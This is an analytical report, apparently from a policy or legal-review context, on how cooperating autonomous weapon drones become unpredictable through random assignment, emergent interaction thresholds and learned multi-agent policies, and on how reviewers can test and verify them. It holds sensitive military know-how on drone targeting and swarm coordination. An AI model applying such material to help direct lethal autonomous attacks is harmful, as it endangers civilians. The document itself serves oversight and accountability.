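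Chance also helps with problems that have too many possible answers to check. Six drones and three objects allowed 729 assignments in the earlier example, while 20 drones and ten objects allow 100 billion billion. Researchers call choosing among them the weapon-target assignment problem. In the usual form of the problem, the software multiplies each target's value by the probability that every weapon sent against it fails, adds up the results, and looks for the assignment with the lowest total. If each weapon has an 80% chance of destroying its target, a target worth 10 adds 2 to the total when one weapon attacks it and 0.4 when two do.

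Simulated annealing is one way to search. The program starts with any assignment and repeatedly tries a small random change, such as swapping the targets of two drones. It keeps every change that improves the total. It also keeps some that make the total worse, with a probability that falls as the search goes on. If it kept only improvements, it could get stuck at an assignment that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, report that simulated annealing and similar methods have dominated research on the larger versions of the problem.

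Two runs of such a search on the same data can end with different assignments that score equally well. These assignments can still differ in important ways that the score omits. Mammadov and colleagues minimise a total that contains only the value of the surviving targets and the cost of the weapons. It has no term for civilian harm, although they write that better assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage.

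Suppose two drones, one carrying a heavy charge and the other a light one, are assigned to a rocket launcher next to a clinic and a radar in an empty field. Each target is worth 10, and each drone has an 80% chance of destroying either one. The expected value of the surviving targets is 4 whichever drone goes to the launcher, so a randomised search might send the heavy charge to the launcher one day and to the radar the next. A search without randomness would make the same choice every day, even if that choice was to send the heavy charge to the launcher. Both methods need a rule that keeps the heavy charge away from the clinic.

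### How common random choice is in weapons

Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that randomised algorithms were rare in safety-critical systems, citing a conference paper from 2002. That paper is weak evidence about cooperating weapons, which hardly existed when it was published. The evidence for Hayir's claim of "increasing use" is no better, because recent publications describe research rather than weapons in service.

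Random choice is common in that research. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) find in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* that researchers most often use heuristics, which look for a good assignment without proving that it is the best. Many of the heuristics they list, such as genetic algorithms, normally rely on random draws. But they also report that exact methods can now solve problems with more than 10,000 targets and weapons if all the targets are known at the start. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) assigns defending drones to attackers with a standard solver for assignment problems. In the method that Mammadov and colleagues propose, units bid for targets based on a calculation of how much each weapon would add. Designers therefore often have an alternative to random choice, and a manufacturer who says that a group needs it should be able to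 explain why.

The timing of the random draws also matters. If a randomised search runs before launch and produces a fixed plan, people can read the plan and reject it, and the randomness has no further effect on what they can predict. If the search runs again in flight, the group may follow an assignment that nobody has seen. That can happen without randomness too. Pytlak and colleagues use an exact method, but their software plans afresh as new targets appear, so its later assignments depend on arrivals that a real defender can't foresee at the start.

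### Twenty drones and two sites

Random choice in flight is most attractive for very large groups. In *A Probabilistic Guidance Approach to Swarm-to-Swarm Engagement Problem*, Uzun and Üre (2020) argue that the non-random methods developed for 10 or 20 units need too much computation for hundreds or thousands. They instead divide an area into cells and give every unit a table of probabilities for moving from one cell to another. At each step, a unit determines which cell it is in, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and uses that number to select its next cell from the table.

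According to *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021), units with a fixed table don't need to communicate. The survey also shows a simulation in which a million units guided by changing probabilities form the shape of the Taj Mahal. Bandyopadhyay, Chung and Hadaegh (2014) tested a related method on real quadrotors in *Probabilistic and Distributed Control of a Large-Scale Swarm of Autonomous Agents*, but they used only several, so the evidence for very large groups comes from simulation.

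If each of 20 drones independently chooses site A with probability 0.7 and site B otherwise, the expected number at A is 20 × 0.7 = 14. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from 14, is the square root of 20 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 2. At least ten drones go to A with probability 0.98, so a commander can rely on that many but cannot know in advance whether any particular drone will be among them.

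This calculation assumes that the drones choose independently, as Uzun and Üre also assume. Suppose instead that the lead drone makes one draw and broadcasts it, so that all 20 go to the same site. On half of the missions, jamming blocks the broadcast and each drone draws for itself. Each drone still goes to A with probability 0.7, and the expected number at A is still 14. But the choices of any two drones now have a correlation of 0.5, which multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 and raises the standard deviation to about 6.6.

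A programming mistake could make things worse. If all 20 drones start their random number generators from the same value, they will draw the same numbers and all go to one site.

| How the drones choose | Expected number at A | Standard deviation | Chance of at least ten at A | Chance of none at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each draws for itself | 14 | 2.0 | 98% | Practically zero |
| Shared draw on half of the missions | 14 | 6.6 | 84% | 15% |
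| Same draw for all | 14 | 9.2 | 70% | 30% |

In the last case the number at A is never close to 14. A manufacturer could truthfully state the same average for all three groups, so a reviewer can learn very little from the average without evidence that the draws are independent. The British idea of a system whose overall activity is predictable, although its individual actions may not be, requires the same evidence. The overall activity is predictable when many units choose independently, but it may be no more predictable than a single coin toss if they copy each other.

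Even with independent draws, a lawyer may need to know how many heavily armed drones go to a site, rather than the total. Suppose that four of the 20 drones carry heavy charges, that site A is close to houses, and that the commander's estimate of civilian harm holds only if no more than two heavy charges go there. The group would meet its target of ten drones at site A on 98% of missions, but on 65% of missions it would send at least three heavy charges there, and the commander's estimate would not hold.

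Random assignment differs from the random effects that weapons have always had. Nobody can say where a particular artillery shell will land, but shells scatter around a point that a person has chosen, and the person can compare the likely spread with what is nearby. A random assignment can send a drone to any of several points kilometres apart, with different people around each. A practical test is to go through the outcomes that chance could realistically produce and ask whether the attack would be acceptable in each. If it would, the draw does little harm. If some outcomes would be unacceptable, the programmer should exclude them, for example by fixing the destination of the four heavy drones and leaving only the other 16 to chance.

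### Replaying a random decision

Most computers make random choices with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A simple version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8 and 11, and anyone who starts from 7 gets the same sequence. If numbers from 0 to 7 send the first bomber and numbers from 8 to 15 send the second, an investigator who knows the seed can work out which bomber each draw would have sent. Real generators use far larger numbers but work on the same principle.

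An investigator with the seed, the software and the recorded inputs can therefore rerun a random decision and get the same result. If planners set the seed before launch and already knew the inputs, they could work out the choice in advance. Some devices draw their numbers from physical noise instead, so their logs have to contain every number drawn. Either way the record needs protection, because an enemy who obtained the seed could use it to predict the drones' choices.

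In a cooperating group, however, the inputs include messages from other units, and these can make a replay give the wrong result. For example, a drone might draw a new number each time it receives a message and use the latest one to pick the bomber. If two messages arrive before the decision, the toy generator has reached 1 and the first bomber goes, but if three arrive, it has reached 8 and the second bomber goes. An investigator who has the right seed but doesn't know that the third message arrived before the decision will name the wrong bomber. The order of messages can matter even without random draws. If two drones offer to take a target and the first offer to arrive wins, a few milliseconds of radio delay can determine which of them attacks.

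Sensor noise causes similar trouble. Suppose a drone has a rule to turn back when its battery falls below 20%. The sensor reads 19.96% and the drone turns back, but the log rounds the reading to 20.0%. In the replay the drone carries on, and every later decision that depended on its absence comes out differently. A useful log has to contain the exact readings the software used and the order in which each unit received its messages.

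Good records may be hard to get from a weapon. Mammadov and colleagues want units to transmit as little as possible, because an enemy can use radio signals to locate them. A group that limits its transmissions this way cannot send back copies of its logs throughout the flight, and drones that explode on their targets destroy the logs they carry. For an attack drone, an assessor should ask which records survive a successful mission, as well as which records the software makes.

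### Emergent behaviour without any randomness

A group can also be hard to predict when its software contains no random draws, because its behaviour can emerge from interactions between the units. The classic example of emergent behaviour is flocking. *The Convergence of Bird Flocking* (Chazelle, 2009) analyses a model in which each bird repeatedly adjusts its velocity towards the average velocity of its neighbours, defined as the birds within a fixed distance. Flocks form even though the rule contains no instruction to form them.

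Three drones are enough to show how sensitive such a rule can be. Drone B is 60 metres east of drone A, and drone C is 99 metres east of B. All three have the same northward speed, but C is also drifting east at 6 metres per second. Ten times a second, each drone changes its velocity to the average of its own velocity and those of all drones within 100 metres.

After the first tenth of a second, C is 99.6 metres from B and still in range. B averages the eastward speeds of all three drones (0, 0 and 6) and gets 2. C averages its own speed with B's and gets 3. A has only B in range, so its eastward speed stays at 0. At the next step, A, B and C have eastward speeds of 1, 1.7 and 2.5. The differences in speed keep shrinking, the gap between B and C never reaches 100 metres, and all three drones settle at about 1.7 metres per second.

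If C starts one metre further away, at 100 metres, it is out of range after the first tenth of a second. A and B never react to it and continue due north, while C keeps drifting east at its original speed. After 100 seconds, C is 700 metres from B. In the first case it would have been about 100 metres away, and the whole group would have moved about 170 metres east. A person who knew the exact starting positions could calculate either outcome by hand, but could not tell which would happen if they knew the positions only to within two metres.

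The sensitivity comes from the cut-off at 100 metres. Averaging alone smooths out differences, but the cut-off turns a tiny difference in distance into a yes or no. Software for cooperating weapons is likely to contain many such thresholds, for instance the radio range, the confidence needed to report a target, or the battery level at which a drone turns back. Engineers can soften them, as Chazelle does with a rule that keeps two birds linked if the distance between them has changed only very slightly. Without that rule, a group could alternate forever between one flock and two. An assessor can ask for a list of thresholds and test the group just above and below each one.

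In Chazelle's model, every bird eventually settles on a fixed direction, but the network of neighbours can keep changing for a number of steps given by a tower of powers of two. Such towers grow as 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has almost 20,000 digits. The tower's height grows only with the logarithm of the number of birds, but the number of steps is still unimaginably large for quite modest flocks. Chazelle points out that the result does not describe real birds, and real drones would run out of battery long before then. Still, it is a reason for testers to be cautious about groups that seem to have settled, since two flocks that have been flying steadily for an hour may be on slowly converging courses.

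*The Dynamics of Influence Systems* (2012) studies a related class of models, in which fixed rules determine how agents influence each other, and shows that four agents are enough to produce chaos. In its example, two of the agents approach the same point, so their destination is easy to predict, but the order in which they proceed is chaotic. A weapon group with this property might always reach its target even though nobody could predict which drone would arrive first. Some of these systems can also simulate any computer program. Because no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, no method can answer every question about how such systems will behave in the long run. These are mathematical constructions, and a designer can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping the rules simple and the missions short, but they show that a group can be unpredictable without making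 random choices.

In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a study of American military thinking, Hälterlein (2025) finds three sources of unwanted emergent behaviour: interactions within the swarm, interactions with a human operator, and the environment. In the drone example above, an operator who moved C by one metre to tidy up the formation might split the group. Hälterlein also reports that the same simulated scenario can end very differently depending on the swarm's initial state. In a study he cites, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found it difficult to predict collective behaviour from the rules individual units follow, or to know in advance whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

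Hälterlein concludes from this that neither human supervision nor programming in advance can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks by autonomous swarms. That is probably true, but it also applies to most weapons, and it doesn't distinguish a group that occasionally flies in the wrong formation from one that occasionally attacks the wrong building. The importance of emergent behaviour depends on what the units are allowed to do while it happens. Losing drone C is a nuisance if the three drones can release their charges only inside an area that a person has approved, but if each drone is allowed to attack whatever it finds below it, the difference between 99 and 100 metres could change who is attacked.

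Interaction can create risks even when every unit follows its rules correctly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, describes a fictional team in which a reconnaissance drone classifies an object as an enemy and the attack drones classify it differently. The team could rely on the drone with the best sensors, call off the strike if any drone is uncertain, or let each attack drone act on its own classification. CNAS (2025) concludes that the risks from such a team are not simply the sum of the risks from each platform. Separate approvals of the reconnaissance drone and the attack drone therefore do not amount to approval of the two together.

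Designers accept these difficulties because decentralised swarms, as Verbruggen notes, resist disrupted communications best. An armed force that expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to choose a decentralised swarm, even though its behaviour is harder to predict.

### Whether chance puts a decision beyond understanding

Random choice alone does not prevent people from understanding how a system reached its decision. Hayir's worry that they cannot untangle this fits a learned policy much better than a random draw. With a randomised algorithm, an engineer can read the whole procedure, see which options it allows and how likely each one is, and identify the random number that determined the choice.

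"The draw was 8, so the second bomber went" fully explains what happened but doesn't justify the attack. Whoever put both bombers into the draw has to justify it by showing that either would have been acceptable. A reviewer can therefore assess a random choice before launch by examining the options, without having to guess the result.

Local interaction is a bigger obstacle, because there may be no list of options to examine. Nobody programmed the three drones to choose between staying together and splitting up. The choice arose only from where they happened to be when a threshold applied. An investigator with complete records could still reconstruct it step by step and understand it afterwards. The commander, who needs to know before launch what the group might do, may have to rely on trials of the whole group and on limits that hold however the drones arrange themselves.

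## Judging what machine learning does to the understanding of joint decisions

Weapons can use machine learning to recognise objects and to choose actions together, and the choices of action are harder for people to check. A program that recognises objects learns from labelled images, such as those the British soldiers supplied, and outputs a label like "truck". Anyone who looks at the image can usually see whether the label is wrong. A program that chooses actions learns from the results of many practice missions and outputs an instruction like "turn left". An image can't show whether turning left was right, because that depends on what the other drones do next.

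Either program may be a black box, which Hayir attributes to calculations too complex for human perception. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand its parts but there are too many connections to trace, and opaque in principle if not even its developers can say what the parts mean. They think nearly every system trained on large datasets is both. When several learned programs cooperate, explaining a decision also requires knowing how the programs came to depend on each other.

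### Learning to act together

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually chooses the actions that led to higher rewards more often. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several units train together and all receive the same reward for the group's result.

Suppose drones A and B practise in a simulator against a rocket launcher and a radar. Both earn 1 if they attack different targets and 0 if they attack the same one. Each drone keeps an estimate of the reward for each target, starting at 0. It usually picks the target with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. After each trial it updates its estimate for the target it picked. In Q-learning, a common method that Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use for their agents,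 the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next step − old estimate)

Here α determines how far one trial moves the estimate, and γ determines how much later rewards count. If α is 0.1 and the mission ends after a single choice, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the reward.

In the first trial, A happens to pick the launcher and B the radar. Each earns 1, and A's estimate for the launcher and B's for the radar rise to 0.1, so they will probably make the same choices again. After 20 such successes, both estimates are about 0.88, and the drones cooperate without exchanging messages. If A had started with the radar and B with the launcher, they would have settled on the opposite arrangement, which earns just as much.

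A attacks the launcher because B attacks the radar, and B attacks the radar because A attacks the launcher. A reviewer therefore cannot find the reason for A's choice in any feature of the launcher.

Real tasks involve too many situations for a table of estimates, so engineers use a neural network, which calculates an estimate from what the unit senses. Gross and colleagues used networks with three layers of 512 artificial neurons each for tasks as simple as covering landmarks without colliding. The connections between these layers alone contain more than 500,000 adjustable numbers. In some experiments all agents shared one network, while in others each agent trained its own and treated the other agents as part of the environment.

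Some methods use information about the whole group during training, although each unit must later act on only what it can sense itself. A drone may then behave in ways that made sense given where its partners were and what they did in training. Suppose drone 5 has a truck straight ahead and turns away from it. In training, whenever drone 6 was 150 metres to the right, drone 6 attacked the truck, so drone 5 received more reward for going elsewhere. This time drone 6 is in the same position, but its bomb release has jammed. Drone 5 cannot sense this, so it turns away and neither drone attacks the truck. Someone who examined only drone 5 would see a drone with a working bomb turning away from an approved target.

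### Dividing the credit

A shared reward doesn't show which unit earned it. Suppose that after the 20 successes, drone A tries the radar, so both drones attack it and earn 0. B's estimate for the radar falls from 0.88 to 0.79, although B did the same thing as before. Such errors may average out over thousands of trials, but they don't always. Gross and colleagues mention research on "lazy agents", which receive the wrong credit in training and learn not to contribute to the common goal.

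Investigators face a similar problem after a strike. They could rerun the mission in a simulator without one of the drones and see what changes. If either of two drones could have destroyed the target alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither seems to have mattered. Removing either one makes the attack fail if both were needed to destroy the target, so each drone seems to account for the whole result.

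The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids these odd results. It adds the drones one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Each drone then gets half the credit, whether the target needed one drone or two. That is fair, but a commander cannot tell from it whether the attack would still work if one drone were lost. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes such methods for measuring contributions without showing how one unit's failure spreads to the others.

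### Messages without a dictionary

Designers can also let the units develop their own messages by giving them symbols without meanings, which the units learn to use in whatever way earns more reward. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) traces this work back to systems from 2016 and warns that the resulting protocols are often brittle and hard to interpret or debug.

Two units can work together perfectly while using the same symbols in opposite ways. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple game. A sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal to a receiver, which cannot see the light and must open or close a switch. One action is right for each colour, and both agents receive the same reward, but the sender never sees what the receiver did. Each agent plays both roles.

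Suppose the first agent sends X for red and Y for green, while the second sends Y for red and X for green. If each has learned how to respond to the other's signals, the switch is always in the right position. But the first agent would do the wrong thing if it received its own signal.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times. By the end of training, the pairs coordinated perfectly, but in about 40% of the runs the sender would almost never have responded to its own signal the way the receiver did. When a third agent joined, the average reward was only 80% of the maximum after another 10,000 rounds. A newcomer to a pair whose members misunderstand each other hears one agent use X for red and the other use X for green, so it cannot learn what X means. Groups of three whose members had all practised with each other from the start almost always developed shared meanings and could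 take in a fourth agent without trouble.

Drones in the same airspace can often see what their partners do, so they may be less prone to this mistake. Still, the experiment shows that a perfect record with fixed partners is poor evidence that the units share a language. Testers can look for such misunderstandings by swapping partners.

Researchers have also tried to translate learned messages. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) trained "speakers" to describe an image in a short string of symbols and "listeners" to pick that image from several. Their algorithm sorts the messages by a property of the image, such as its shapes, and looks for positions in the string that always hold the same symbol.

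On drawings of two shapes, the algorithm produced a partial dictionary. With one image-processing method, seven of the ten positions in the messages never changed. The other three carried some information about the shapes, such as that both were filled in, but didn't always show which was which. The algorithm found nothing about how the shapes were placed relative to each other. The listeners picked the right image only about 24% of the time, so this information may have been missing from the messages. But the algorithm could also overlook a relation that the speakers expressed less regularly. A message about "the truck to the right of the clinic" would be of little use without the spatial relation.

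On photographs of people, animals and round objects, the listeners were right 94–95% of the time. Yet the speakers did not send similar messages for similar images, and for one speaker each rule matched a whole string of symbols to a single property, such as skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with such languages. The photographs differed from the drawings in too many ways for the comparison to show that better communication is harder to read. Still, the results show that units can communicate very accurately in a language with almost no structure for people to learn.

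### What explanations of group behaviour capture

The most encouraging result comes from simulated predators and prey. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) penalised the prey for being caught and, slightly, for moving. The prey formed groups, though they were not directly rewarded for doing so.

To find out why, Mi and colleagues placed an imaginary prey at every point on the map, fed what it would sense into the trained network, and coloured the point according to how sharply the network made the prey turn. The colours changed abruptly along lines equally far from the two nearest predators. Prey on either side of a line turned in different directions to escape, and the real prey gathered along the lines. This is a good explanation because it predicts where the group will go without anyone needing to understand the network's individual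 numbers.

However, the researchers had to hold the predators still for much of the experiment to see the pattern clearly. In a walled area, they also had to give the prey a false position for the predators to separate the walls' effect from the predators'. An investigator could do the same in a simulator, but would not know in advance whether a weapon's behaviour followed such a simple pattern.

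Mi and colleagues also retrained the prey without certain inputs. Prey that could not sense which way their neighbours were facing still coordinated, but prey that could not sense relative positions did not. This shows which information prey need in order to coordinate. It is weaker evidence about how the original prey coordinated, because retraining produces a new network.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) describes a group's behaviour from outside. Suppose that in one run, one robot completes task A, another completes task B, and both then help with task C. The method draws a diagram that places A and B before C but in no fixed order. From many such runs, it then generates sentences about which tasks "must" come before others and which "may" need to.

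In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the combined diagrams, compared with 3.1 with separate diagrams for each robot. In another study, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour better with the new explanations than with the older kind.

The robots moved on simple grids, rescuing people or fetching goods, and the method worked much less well when they acted more independently of each other. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, it found 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. A list of 153 things that may have had to happen first would explain little to an investigator. Even a finding that one task must come before another only summarises past runs. If task A came before task C in 100 runs, the robots could still do C first in the next. The diagrams also don't show why the networks made one order more likely than another.

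Shefin and colleagues tested a method for finding the source of a failure. They made one unit take bad actions in two simulated tasks, then used the method to try to identify that unit. The method raises an alarm when a unit reaches a state in which small changes in what it senses could greatly change what it does. It then works backwards to find which unit's actions were making the disturbance worse. In one run, unit 3 made the forced errors but unit 1 triggered the first alarm, so someone who trusted that alarm would have repaired the wrong unit.

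Across the set-ups, the method found the right unit in 88.2–99.4% of cases. When the first alarm was misleading, working backwards corrected it in 40–71% of cases. But the researchers had planted every failure, so each had exactly one source. Two agents that use X and Y in opposite ways can each work well with their own training partner, so it would make little sense to ask which is faulty.

Gross and colleagues used disagreement between agents as a warning sign. Agents trained on a shared reward should expect roughly the same result, so a large difference between their estimates suggests that they will not coordinate well. In one example, two agents expected a result of around −40, their estimates differed by 4.5, and the actual result was −83. Both estimates were wrong by about 40, so the difference of 4.5 explains little of the failure, although Gross and colleagues say it helps to explain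 it. In 63–85% of the failures in one of the simulated games, the agents' estimates never differed enough to trigger the warning.

A fluent description can be even more misleading than a number. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that wrote an account of every run in three simulated tasks. Each account comes with a record of the key moments so that people can check it, but having an account of every run does not show that the accounts are correct. In the same work, researchers retrained a group of agents on plain instructions such as "avoid collisions" and "team coordination". The group did not learn to do what the instructions described, and its success rate fell from 80% to 0.5% or less after each one.

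### Units that learned apart

Many experiments study agents that trained together, but drones from different manufacturers may meet for the first time in the field. Suppose one company trains drone A to attack the launcher and drone B to attack the radar, while another company trains them to do the reverse. Both companies can truthfully report perfect results. But if an army flies the first company's A with the second company's B, both drones attack the launcher and neither attacks the radar.

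CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes a fictional scenario set in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers. These are drones that can circle before diving onto a target. One classifies the object as an enemy tank, and the other classifies it with high certainty as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents the operators from settling which classification is right, the batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

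Comparing the two drones' confidence would not settle whether the vehicle is a tank. Suppose that a tank and a friendly carrier were equally likely beforehand, that the drones make mistakes independently, and that each reports 95% confidence. If both are right 95% of the time, their reports cancel out and the chance of a tank is 50%. But one company may have trained its software on vehicles in the open, so that among trees it is right only 60% of the time. If that company's drone reports the friendly carrier, the chance of a tank is 93%. If it reports the tank, the chance is 7%, yet the operator would receive the same two messages in all three cases.

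Learned recognition alone can put the two munitions in this difficulty, even without a learned policy for cooperation. A common radio format lets the drones exchange their conflicting reports but does not resolve them. Their makers could write a simple rule for that, for instance that neither drone attacks if either reports a friendly vehicle. This would sometimes let a tank escape, but a reviewer could understand the rule without knowing how either drone recognises vehicles. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon explore behavioural standards for such situations, similar to the procedures that human operators learn.

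### Whether opacity rules out responsible use

Wood and Rebera set out the case against opaque autonomous weapons before they answer it. If recognition software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, the mistake is harmless when a guard checks the camera footage before acting, but with an autonomous weapon there may be nobody to check. Without knowing what causes such mistakes, people can't know where the weapon should not be used. A commander who launches it anyway may be negligent, because they could foresee dangerous mistakes even without knowing which ones.

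In reply, they argue that people can use such systems responsibly if they have good judgement, good character and at least a minimal knowledge of what the systems do. On this view, judgement partly means seeing what a situation calls for, and people cannot reduce it to rules and program it into a machine. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss a reason not to attack. They think it matters more that a person with sound judgement decides when to use the system than that this person understands its calculations.

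People rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and soldiers follow bomb-sniffing dogs without knowing how a dog tells one smell from another. If a weapon had an equally good record, it would be odd to reject it only because it contains a neural network.

However, a record is useful only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. Aspirin stays the same from month to month, and no enemy is trying to make it fail. A weapon's software can change with an update, and Wood and Rebera themselves point out that developers may retrain a system before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An enemy will also look for conditions that the trials left out. Good judgement doesn't make up for this, because a commander who doesn't know what makes a weapon fail has little to base a judgement on. The commander also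 can't correct the weapon after launch if jamming has cut the link.

The reply therefore works best for narrow tasks in familiar conditions, such as intercepting drones over open sea, and much less well for attacks in a town. When weapons cooperate, those conditions also include the other weapons in the group. A record of reliability for five drones with the same software may not hold after a sixth joins or two of the five receive an update. An army that relies on tested reliability would have to treat each new combination as a new weapon until trials showed otherwise.

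### In research or in service

Learned cooperation seems to be mainly a research topic so far. *Flying by Inference* (2026) reviews work in which drones learned to cooperate in pursuit, coverage and surveillance, and describes interpretability and unfamiliar missions as open challenges. Researchers also study such cooperation for combat between aircraft, as in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Neither paper is evidence that armed forces use learned cooperation.

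Public descriptions of Swarmer's drones do not show whether a programmer wrote the rule for choosing the bomber or training produced it. STM advertises AI for splitting a group of Kargus, but "AI" can also mean a handwritten planning program. Hayir's worry about learned joint decisions therefore remains a forecast. A software update could make it come true without any visible change in the drones.

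A reviewer should ask separately how a drone recognises objects and how it cooperates with other drones. A drone may recognise trucks with a neural network that nobody can explain, yet choose its partner with ten lines of code that any engineer can read. If the manufacturer says only that the drone "uses AI", the reviewer cannot tell which of its decisions are hard to understand.

### What a replay leaves unexplained

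Suppose a group with a learned policy attacks the trench, and an investigator wants to know why it sent the first bomber. The investigator can rerun the decision from the log and get the same result, as with a random draw. A replay fully explains a random draw, but for a learned policy it shows only that these inputs lead to the first bomber.

The investigator can then change the inputs one at a time. If lowering the first bomber's battery from 60% to 50% makes the network switch to the second bomber, the battery evidently mattered. But it may have mattered only because the reconnaissance drone was to the west. With 20 inputs and ten possible values for each, there are 100 billion billion combinations to try.

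A learned policy is harder to review before launch than a random choice. A reviewer can check the options in a random choice, but a learned policy comes with no list of the situations in which its choice will change, and trials reveal only some of them.

Cooperation makes this harder, because the reason for one unit's choice may lie in another unit's network or in an accident early in their training. Drone A's software contains a high estimate for the launcher, but no record that the estimate is high because drone B happened to pick the radar early in training. A reviewer who inspects one drone, with all its software and complete logs, may still be unable to explain what it does.

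## Testing the group before it is used

Two drones are searching for a rocket launcher next to a clinic. The commander's estimate of civilian harm allows for only one bomb there, so the first drone to find the launcher broadcasts a claim and attacks, and a drone that has received a claim stays away. A tester flies each drone alone, and it attacks the launcher every time. The tester then sends it a claim by radio, and it stays away every time, so both drones pass. But if they find the launcher within a fraction of a second of each other, neither receives the other's claim in time, and both drop their bombs.

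More tests of either drone alone would not reveal this problem, because it lies in the delay between them. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) describes the same difficulty for robots in general, where engineers may verify each robot in a team and still need another method to verify the team, because it might behave differently. Faults within single drones are easier to allow for, because engineers can calculate their combined effect from the reliability of each drone, which they cannot do for a double attack. For example, if each of 20 drones works on 99.9% of missions and they fail independently, all 20 work on 98% of missions.

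### Why testers cannot try everything

If each of 20 drones can be searching, attacking, waiting or returning, the group has 4²⁰ joint states, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer checking 1,000 states per second would need almost 35 years to check them all, and that would still leave out the drones' positions, the order of events and the surroundings. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that an autonomous system may meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios.

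If the drones are identical and only the number in each mode matters, the possibilities to check fall to 1,771. If four of the drones carry heavy charges, the tester has to count those four separately, which raises the number to 33,915. A computer can still check them all, but someone has to realise beforehand that the charges matter.

Testers can also aim only to cover every pair of drones in every pair of modes. There are 3,040 of these combinations, but each run covers 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen runs are enough. These runs can miss a fault that appears only when three drones are in particular modes.

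A structured search for hazards helps testers decide which cases to test. The guidebook describes a team that examined a drone controlled by a neural network after the mandatory safety procedures but before its flight tests. The team looked for commands that might be missing, wrong, badly timed or too long, and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The same search would probably have caught the double attack, which happens because a claim arrives too late.

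### Proof and model checking

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program obeys a rule in every case the proof covers, including cases nobody tried. It suits the rules of a single unit, such as "never attack after receiving a claim", which may depend on only a few lines of code. The proof assumes that the hardware runs the code correctly and that the rule expresses what people want. Both drones at the clinic obey the rule about claims, so a proof about each would be correct but would not prevent the second bomb.

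Proofs about several robots at once quickly become too large. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, mention earlier work that used temporal logic to state rules for individual robots and for the whole swarm, but covered only two or three robots. Designers can make these proofs easier by planning the robots' interactions in a formal language from the start, as *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) proposes. This approach is meant to complement testing.

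In probabilistic model checking, a computer explores every state of a simplified model of the group and calculates how likely the group is to reach a bad state. For the two drones, it would soon find the sequence that ends in a double attack. Suppose each drone independently finds the launcher during a ten-second pass, with every moment equally likely, and a claim takes 0.3 seconds to arrive. The chance that both attack is then 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. This figure is exact for the model, but it matches the real chance only if the ten seconds and the 0.3 seconds are right.

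Models of robot groups usually have to be simplified before they can be checked. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that model checking was feasible for fewer than four robots when the model stayed close to their actual control software. Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled five robots by counting how many were in each state. The robots fetch items in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square, pick new directions at random, and must never enter a zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers checked about 55 properties and found that the robots broke the fire-exit rule. However, they built the model from the averaged results of many simulated runs, so it describes a typical run and could miss a failure that happens in only a few.

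### Simulation and the field

Simulation can handle far more units than model checking, but it shows how often a failure occurs only under the simulated conditions. If a simulator delivers every radio message instantly, the two drones never attack together. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, they do so in 6% of runs, and this rises to 44% if 40% of the claims are also lost.

Message losses of 40% are realistic for small drones. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight quadcopters outdoors, and each received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Their simulator had delivered messages without delay or loss. Delays were also much more variable for two of the quadcopters than for the others, although all eight had the same hardware and software.

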